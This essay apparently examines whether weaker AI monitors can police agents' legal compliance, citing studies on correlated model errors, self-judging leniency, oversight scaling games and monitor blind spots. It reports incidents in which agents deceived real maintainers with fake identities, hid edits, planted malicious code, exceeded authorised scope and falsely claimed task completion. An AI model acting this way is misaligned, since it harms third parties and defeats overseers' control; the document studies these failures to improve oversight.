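Using a monitor from another company may not help much. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite no publicly stated link between them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

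None of these tests was about law, and the models are now old. If the trend has continued, a weaker monitor may have an advantage, because its mistakes should be less similar to the agent's. In the example above, a monitor that is right only 85% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, would catch 85% of the agent's errors, compared with 47.5% for the better monitor. However, it would also wrongly contradict the agent on about 14 actions in every 100, compared with about two for the better monitor.

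### Models judging their own actions

A deployer can have a copy of the agent judge a run by adding a question to the end of the agent's own conversation or by pasting the transcript into a new one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in ten models and found that models tend to judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn.

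In one test, models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated whether the fixes worked. In a new conversation, they rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating came as a follow-up question, and to 89% when the model wrote the fix and rated it in the same response. Most of the drop came from models rating broken fixes too highly. In another test, models were up to five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one.

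Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Letting the model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

This complicates the argument that a copy can recover everything the agent had in mind. Adding the question to the agent's own conversation puts the copy in the agent's exact state and lets it use the agent's cache. This method recovers the agent's context most completely and with the least computation, but it also makes the judge lenient. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the transcript to a new conversation avoids the problem fairly easily. The copy then has the same text and weights but no longer starts from the agent's state, and it will still make any mistake that comes from the weights.

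A deployer could easily miss this bias in testing. When models rated fixes that another model had written, the follow-up question worked as well as a new conversation. A monitor tested only on stored examples would therefore look better than it is. The study's tasks were short, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hundreds of steps.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

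Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be than the model it oversees. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

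p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability by a public chatbot ranking and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with it. They used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability. Their estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight succeeds only if every step in the chain succeeds.

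| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

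With debate, the judge was right 51.7% of the time, almost no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so debate is barely an exception.

The games also differed in which side gained from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better, but stronger Houdinis did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder for reviewers to detect.

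These success rates probably underestimate how well a legal monitor would do in the ordinary case. A Houdini is trying to win, whereas an agent that misreads a photo licence isn't hiding anything. The judge in Debate also had to decide without seeing the article under debate, while a legal monitor can read the licence. But each game was much simpler than a 500-step run, and the models were playing roles. The effect of a capability gap also varies greatly with the task, so a deployer would have to measure it on legal work rather than rely on these rates.

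On *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the large open model Qwen3-235B scored about 28 points below the leading group. Versions of that model with and without explicit reasoning differed by only about four points. Guan and colleagues found that extra computation helps weak monitors, but on this evidence a deployer can't count on it to make up for a weaker model's poorer grasp of the law.

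### How much law models know

Models' scores on legal tests have risen quickly. According to Lawfare, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. On LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks in Chinese, the strongest general-purpose models scored above 73%, and the top three were statistically tied. Most strong models did better on exam questions than on advising clients.

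These scores help the case for a weaker monitor. o3 is an old model by late 2026, but a model that can earn an A+ on a law exam probably knows enough law to recognize most of the clear violations, which are the ones O'Keefe and colleagues care about most. If the agent is much better at law than its monitor, the gap should matter mainly in difficult cases.

The scores are weaker evidence of reliability at work. Lawfare points out that law varies by jurisdiction, that test questions can leak into training data, and that the quality of a brief or contract is partly a matter of opinion. Results can also change over time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested models on rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions, reports that several of its earlier results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and software. The benchmark has had problems, including a finding that its creators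 withdrew, but a deployer would still be wise to retest a legal monitor after every update.

### When models disagree about a rule

Two capable models can read the same facts and the same rule and still reach different verdicts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. They adapted the rules from the document Anthropic used to guide its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two rules, including one that required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

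Statutes are usually more precise than that, and courts have settled many of their ambiguities, so models would probably agree more often about real law. But vague standards such as "reasonable" are common in law too. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) and several earlier studies also find that models' readings of legal language are unstable.

A single model can also give conflicting verdicts on the same conversation. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule on regulated advice, but found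 none when it was given all 57 rules.

The models' overall verdicts conflicted with their rule-by-rule verdicts in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57. Nearly all the significant shifts were towards leniency. The models were judging individual rules differently when the others were present, not just combining their findings wrongly. When they had to give a verdict on every rule in a single response, their overall verdict almost always matched those findings.

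A monitor asked whether the agent broke any law may therefore excuse something it would flag if asked only about copyright. But the rule-by-rule verdicts aren't necessarily right. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation of each rule and checks 57 rules independently, it will flag about 44% of innocent conversations. Some of the growing inconsistency could come from these accumulated false alarms.

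#### Three sources of disagreement

An agent and its monitor could disagree about whether a company may use a photograph in a brochure for any of three reasons. They may have different facts, for example because the email confirming that the company bought advertising rights is missing from the log. They may disagree about what the law says, such as whether a copyright defence is available to businesses. Or they may agree on the facts and the law but apply the law differently, for example because half of the brochure reads like a magazine article and it is unclear whether the photograph is part of an advertisement.

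Only a disagreement about facts means the monitor has lost context. A deployer can test for this by giving the monitor the missing email and checking whether its verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the deployer can give both models the same statement of the law and ask again. Any remaining disagreement is about how to apply the law.

The judges in both studies read the same conversations, so missing facts didn't cause their disagreement. This weakens the argument for leaving legal judgments to the agent, because an agent that judges its own actions has to interpret the same vague rules. Liao and colleagues' results suggest that its verdict would depend partly on which other rules it was given.

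Some legal disagreements have no correct answer for a monitor to find. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park. People who put such questions to a language model, as the American judge Kevin Newsom did with the term "landscaping", tend to assume there is one right answer. If a monitor gives a firm verdict on an open question, the deployer may not realize the question is open. The monitor would be more useful if it reported that lawyers could reasonably disagree, so that the deployer could decide how much legal risk to accept.

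### Whether checking is easier than doing

Defenders of weak monitors can reply that checking is often easier than doing. A person who couldn't have found a proof may still be able to follow it, and a junior lawyer can check a senior colleague's claim about a clause against its wording. Similarly, a monitor only has to judge the finished brochure, without designing it or choosing the photograph.

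This reply works well when the agent has named the legal issue. If the agent writes "clause 4 allows advertising use until 30 June", even a monitor built on an old model should be able to look up clause 4, read the date and compare it with the publication date.

The reply is weaker when the monitor has to identify the legal issue on its own. Suppose the agent analyses the photographer's copyright and correctly concludes that the company has the rights it needs, but the photograph also shows a recognisable person who never agreed to appear in an advertisement. A monitor that checks only the copyright analysis will find no error. To catch the other problem, it has to check whether the company needs that person's consent, a question that appears nowhere in the transcript.

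Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates what a monitor could detect from what it does detect. In Xu's main experiment, a customer asks an assistant for a personal detail, and the monitor must decide whether the reply reveals somebody else's data. Accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. For a monitor that reads a single transcript,

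accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV,

where TV measures how different the transcripts of leaks and clean replies are, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If the assistant gives a plausible address that happens to belong to another customer, TV is 0, and no monitor can do better than chance. If the assistant replies that the delivery address is "O+", which is a blood type, TV is 1, and a 20-line program gets every case right.

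Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on those easy cases. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better. However, a sample of nine models could reveal only a strong relationship, and the best of them, such as Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind of thing for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so they could do most of the checking but often didn't do it unprompted. The same instruction made no difference when the transcript contained no clue.

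Having the relevant fact wasn't enough either. Models that had the customer's true record but no instruction to compare it with the reply scored 68.2%. Six models scored 100% when they had both. This suggests that giving a legal monitor the company's purchasing records will help less than expected unless someone also tells it what to look for in them.

Most legal tests barely measure this ability. According to *Thomson* (2026), 118 of LegalBench's 162 tasks involve interpreting legal texts and only 17 involve spotting issues. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that such benchmarks measure reasoning on questions that somebody has already prepared as a lawyer would. Nobody has prepared a monitor's transcript in this way. It is mostly search results, file edits and error messages, with the legal problem somewhere among them.

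*LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests issue spotting directly, using 430 Chinese civil cases in which experts marked 1,303 disputed issues, about three per case. Models read both sides' claims and list what the parties disagree about. This is easier than a monitor's task in one respect, because the parties have already complained, while the person in the brochure photograph may not know that the brochure exists.

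### What can help a weaker monitor

#### Better instructions and access to the law

The easiest remedy is a checklist written by an expert in the area. For a brochure, it might ask who owns each image, whether the licence covers advertising, whether every recognisable person has consented, and what evidence supports each factual claim. Xu's results suggest that such questions could help a great deal, because the monitor can check for the listed issues instead of having to spot them itself. The checklist only covers issues that the expert thought of.

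General instructions to be thorough are less dependable. When Liao and colleagues made models go through all 57 rules one by one, three of the six became more consistent and two became less consistent. Training a model for consistency and redrafting the rules to make their interactions explicit both worked better. But training can make a model consistently lenient as easily as consistently strict, so somebody first has to decide which reading is right. A study by He and colleagues found that telling models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, generally reduced disagreement between them. The deployer also has to choose this method, and a court may prefer another.

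A monitor can also look up the law instead of relying on its training. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated databases for each jurisdiction that an AI system can consult as it works. This would help a model that finished training before a law changed. But a search for privacy law generally helps only if the monitor already suspects a privacy problem. Xie and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by organising their database around 27 types of legal claim and 441 issues that commonly arise in them. Retrieving entries from it consistently improved models' performance, whereas putting legal knowledge straight into the prompt gave unstable results and sometimes made performance worse.

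#### Questions put to the agent

A weak monitor can ask the agent to explain itself, and an early experiment gives some reason to think this could help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People who used the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. A monitor could similarly ask the agent, "Which message gave you permission to use this photograph?" and then look up the message.

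The monitor must be able to check the agent's answers, because a more capable agent isn't necessarily more candid. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, but 64 of its 331 claims to have finished were false. Questions that ask for a document or a step number are therefore safer than "did you do anything illegal?", because the monitor can check the answers against the transcript.

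#### Escalation to people

The monitor can pass difficult cases to a person, ideally a lawyer. This works only if the monitor recognises that a case is difficult, and it lacks that ability when it fails to spot an issue. A deployer can rely less on the monitor's judgment by automatically sending certain kinds of action for review, such as any large payment or any advertisement that shows a recognisable person.

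People also miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents' work on code. They tested the code and looked over its results, but never ran the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a human check is not a real control if the person gets the wrong evidence or reviews the action only after it has taken effect.

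A monitor that refers the brochure to a lawyer should therefore keep the file from going to the printer, and send the lawyer the licence, the purchasing record and a precise question, such as whether the woman in the photograph on page 3 has agreed to appear in an advertisement. If the monitor sends only the finished brochure and the agent's assurance that the rights are in order, the lawyer may well find nothing obviously wrong and approve it.

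## Cases where an outside reader judges better than the agent

A lawyer who approves a brochure on the agent's word trusts the agent's legal judgment, as does anyone who uses that judgment as the standard a monitor has to reach. Agents can judge badly even when they have the relevant facts. Anthropic mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 convinced itself to fix prices, which it had previously called unethical. Agreeing prices with competitors is illegal in many countries. A monitor that perfectly recovered and accepted the agent's final reasoning would have approved the price-fixing.

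### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether agents running on seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left the agents connected to the open internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

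That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

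The agent carried on after noticing that the website was real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes its conclusion: "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine." AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that the agent called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. A defence lawyer would use that word to argue that the agent didn't think it was harming real people, although a prosecutor would cite the edited posts as a sign that it knew it was doing wrong.

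AISI's own set-up contributed to the agent's behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people. But in other runs it had the instructions it needed and behaved the same way.

The maintainer who refused the code made the right decision with almost none of the agent's context. The maintainer's decision was easier, because rejecting suspicious code from a stranger doesn't require knowing about a security exercise. Even so, the agent's extra context did not make it a better judge of whether to submit the code.

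### Telling the agent that its target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues, who had access to the models' full reasoning, tested whether the agent acted as it did only because it didn't know that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They took the transcript from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, summarised it, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people. From each version, they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

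After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, either by preparing a further attack or by carrying one out. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

The edited summary still contained the agent's ranked list of next steps, which included parts of the attack. Having a plan that conflicted with the facts probably made the model more likely to continue. This difficulty is realistic, because agents on long jobs regularly inherit plans from their own summaries.

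Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and slight or absent in the others.

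Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis of the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs replayed from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four models had the same history, so Mythos 5's high attack rate was mostly due to the model rather than the transcript. A different model reading that transcript would therefore have had a good chance of objecting.

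The clarified runs would be fairly easy cases for a monitor applying a rule about knowledge. The summary contained the facts, and the model could state their significance when asked, but it had no tendency to act on them.

### The same evidence, read from outside

AISI also compared the agent's view of the maintainer with an outside reader's view of the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the tool calls and results from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, without Mythos 5's reasoning. They asked it whether what the agent had found since the summary connected the maintainer with the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a connection in one. Yet when the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the same runs, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated.

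Anthropic's figures show a similar gap in the software-library incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Copies of the model that read the tool results one at a time took 79% of them as signs of a real system, while the agent's reasoning clearly did so for only 1% of its actions. The agent treated the results as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether the system was real. An unreleased research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was investigating whether the internet it had reached was real.

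The outside readers in these comparisons saw less of the transcript than the agent did, and one set of them was the same model as the agent. They judged better because they had no plan that depended on the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI character planted for the exercise. Many human developers use such assistants. In 17% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that a proper exercise would never have it attack a real stranger, so the maintainer must be fake. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was in dispute.

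All the invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured treating the maintainer as simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. They also note that Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. An agent with a supplier's password could argue, just as circularly, that nobody would have given it the password unless it was allowed to copy the customer list.

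The choice of reader matters a great deal. AISI told Mythos 5 to investigate whether the maintainer was real, starting from the agent's own summary. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. In the software-library incident, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the plan, in about 15% by action 250, and almost never between the first compaction and the second. The rate then jumped to about 40% and settled around 30%. A copy that inherits all of the agent's context late in a run may therefore be one of the worst judges, even though it recovers that context best.

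Newer models did better with the same material. When asked about the step at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always acknowledged that the reasoning was biased, while Mythos 5 acknowledged it about 23% of the time. The newer models were judging another model's conduct, though, and Anthropic cautions that they might answer differently about their own.

The isolated readers' judgments also call for some caution. Anthropic had told the original agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the copies that saw single results didn't know this. If the exercise had been sealed off as intended, the copies might have mistaken its imitation websites for real ones while the agent judged correctly. An outside reader needs to see the instructions as well as the evidence, and to be willing to conclude that the instructions are wrong.

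### Models that condemn their own actions

The gap between how models act and how they judge also appears outside cybersecurity. In December 2025, Li and colleagues published a benchmark of what they call outcome-driven constraint violations. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent can meet a performance target by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. In some versions the agent is ordered to produce the result, while in others it is only under pressure to perform. Models that had broken the rules as agents often recognised the same actions as unethical when they assessed them separately.

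Anthropic asked its research model whether it would still take the next step if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those 225 cases it then continued with the task, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing its plan. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

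These results suggest that an agent may make the correct legal judgment when asked directly, but that this self-check has little effect if the agent is free to carry on. A separate monitor can prevent more violations, even if its legal judgment is no better than the agent's, provided its verdict can block the tool call.

The wording of a question can also improve an agent's judgment. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target in its exercise. Asked whether it was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. This result supports asking an agent who gave it permission and what that permission covers.

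But that second question strongly hints at the right answer. Anthropic did not report asking it of an agent that did have permission, and such an agent might also have backed down. Models' answers also shifted for reasons unrelated to the facts. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

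Questioning the agent separately does not always help. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine after it accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried unsuccessfully to abort the task. Anthropic asked it afterwards, at various points, whether it was authorised to test the systems it was using, and it said yes every time. A deployer who relied on that model to review its own run would not have learned that it lacked permission. An outside reader could have noticed that no message in the transcript gave permission and that the agent had already tried to abort the task.

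### Clearer limits

Vague instructions might explain some of this behaviour, so AISI tested what happens when the limits are explicit. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes security exercises, run before Astra's release, in which language models simulated everything the agent could reach. Astra created fake identities, deceived simulated developers and planted malicious code in projects unrelated to its task.

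Astra tended to ask for permission first, which suggests it often recognised that these attacks went beyond its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the automatic reply Astra sometimes took as approval was only an instruction to use its best judgement, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were within bounds, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

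Järviniemi and colleagues later gave results for eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind, along with the main reason that each model's reasoning gave when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
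| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had not found a way to succeed. The reason for stopping can matter in law. Under the Model Penal Code, a person can escape liability for an attempted crime by abandoning it voluntarily, but not if they gave up because it had become harder to carry out. An outside reader who has the agent's reasoning can often tell why it stopped, while the list of actions may look the same either way.

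The models' suspicion that they were being tested may have affected these rates. Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it thinks the victims are real. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which may account for some of their restraint. None of this excuses Astra's attacks, because its instructions prohibited them whether or not the victims were real.

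Anthropic's replays suggest that when a model is reminded of a limit matters, as well as how the limit is worded. When a message restating the limits came immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped in 40%. Without the reminder, it never stopped. An agent hundreds of steps into a job is far from its original instructions, but a monitor can receive the rule again with every action it checks.

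Opus 4.7 responded mainly to statements about permission. It took some action against the real company's website in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed this, to about 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to about 23% of replays, and most of those involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. For this agent, better information about authorisation would have prevented most of the violation. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, because evidence that its target was real didn't deter it until Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

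### When the permission is somewhere else

None of these experiments compared an agent's and an outside reader's legal verdicts on the same actions with a lawyer's answer. They covered authorisation, scope and harm, which only partly overlap with legal tests of consent and knowledge. The agents had usually done something wrong, so a reader who condemned everything would have scored very well. A fair comparison would need an equal number of actions that look unlawful but are not.

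In security testing, a company may hire somebody to break into its own network, and the work looks like a crime to anyone who has not seen the contract. Anthropic ran the classifiers that guard its public models on transcripts of three incidents from its security exercises. All the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while reading the instructions for the exercise and before the agent had done anything wrong. When given only the agents' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. Many of those turns came before the agent reached the public internet, when it was doing the work Anthropic had given it. Anthropic does not use these classifiers during security evaluations because they flag so much.

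In AISI's incident, one outside reader was a model summarising the agent's reasoning, as some providers arrange. At one point in the GitHub attack, its summary was a refusal. Obsolete quotes the model declining to help with deceiving maintainers and evading detection. It had been asked only to summarise, but it correctly identified what it was reading. But Järviniemi and colleagues found refusals of this kind in 15% to 45% of replayed transcripts, depending on the model. A model that refuses because of an attack's subject matter would probably refuse to summarise an authorised test too, so a deployer could not use the refusal to distinguish between them.

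Suppose a company asks an agent to test a client's website, and the client has signed a letter allowing it. If the letter is in the agent's instructions but the monitor reads only the last few steps, the monitor will raise a false alarm, a mistake the agent would not make. Giving the monitor the whole transcript prevents this. If the letter is in a manager's email and the agent has only been told to go ahead, neither the agent nor the monitor has seen it. The agent's decision to proceed then turns out to be lawful because its principal was honest, and the monitor's objection is legally wrong but reasonable given the evidence.

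The deployer can deal with the second case by keeping a register of permissions that lists who gave each one, which systems it covers and when it ends. The monitor could check the register before it flags an access, and ask the principal when an entry is missing. This would also catch cases where the agent reads a permission into a message that didn't give one. In AISI's scenarios, some models that attacked outsiders treated a routine message telling them to continue as authority for the attack.

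Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor helped in the software-library incident, but it makes this problem slightly worse. The monitor can no longer use notes in that reasoning, such as "the client's letter covers the login page", to work out which document to check.

### Appeal judges and witnesses they never saw

Appeal courts also have to decide when someone reading a record can overrule someone who was there. American appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless those are clearly wrong. The Supreme Court explained in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) that only the trial judge can observe a witness's demeanour and tone of voice, which affect whether a listener believes the witness.

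Research supports that reason less than lawyers once assumed. In his 1991 article *Demeanor*, the legal scholar Olin Guy Wellborn reviewed experiments on how well people detect lies and concluded that ordinary people cannot use a witness's demeanour effectively. Some of the evidence suggested that people judged less accurately when they watched a witness than when they read a transcript, because much of the demeanour they observed misled them.

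Deference to trial judges has other justifications, such as their experience in finding facts and the effort of deciding everything twice. These apply poorly to an agent deciding whether its own next step is lawful, because trial judges don't rule on their own conduct and the agent's position is closer to a defendant's. The agent also usually observes nothing like demeanour, since it and the monitor read the same words. Agents that hear or see the people they deal with are an exception, but even for them, Wellborn's review is a reason to test whether the recording improves the monitor's verdicts before paying to store and process it.
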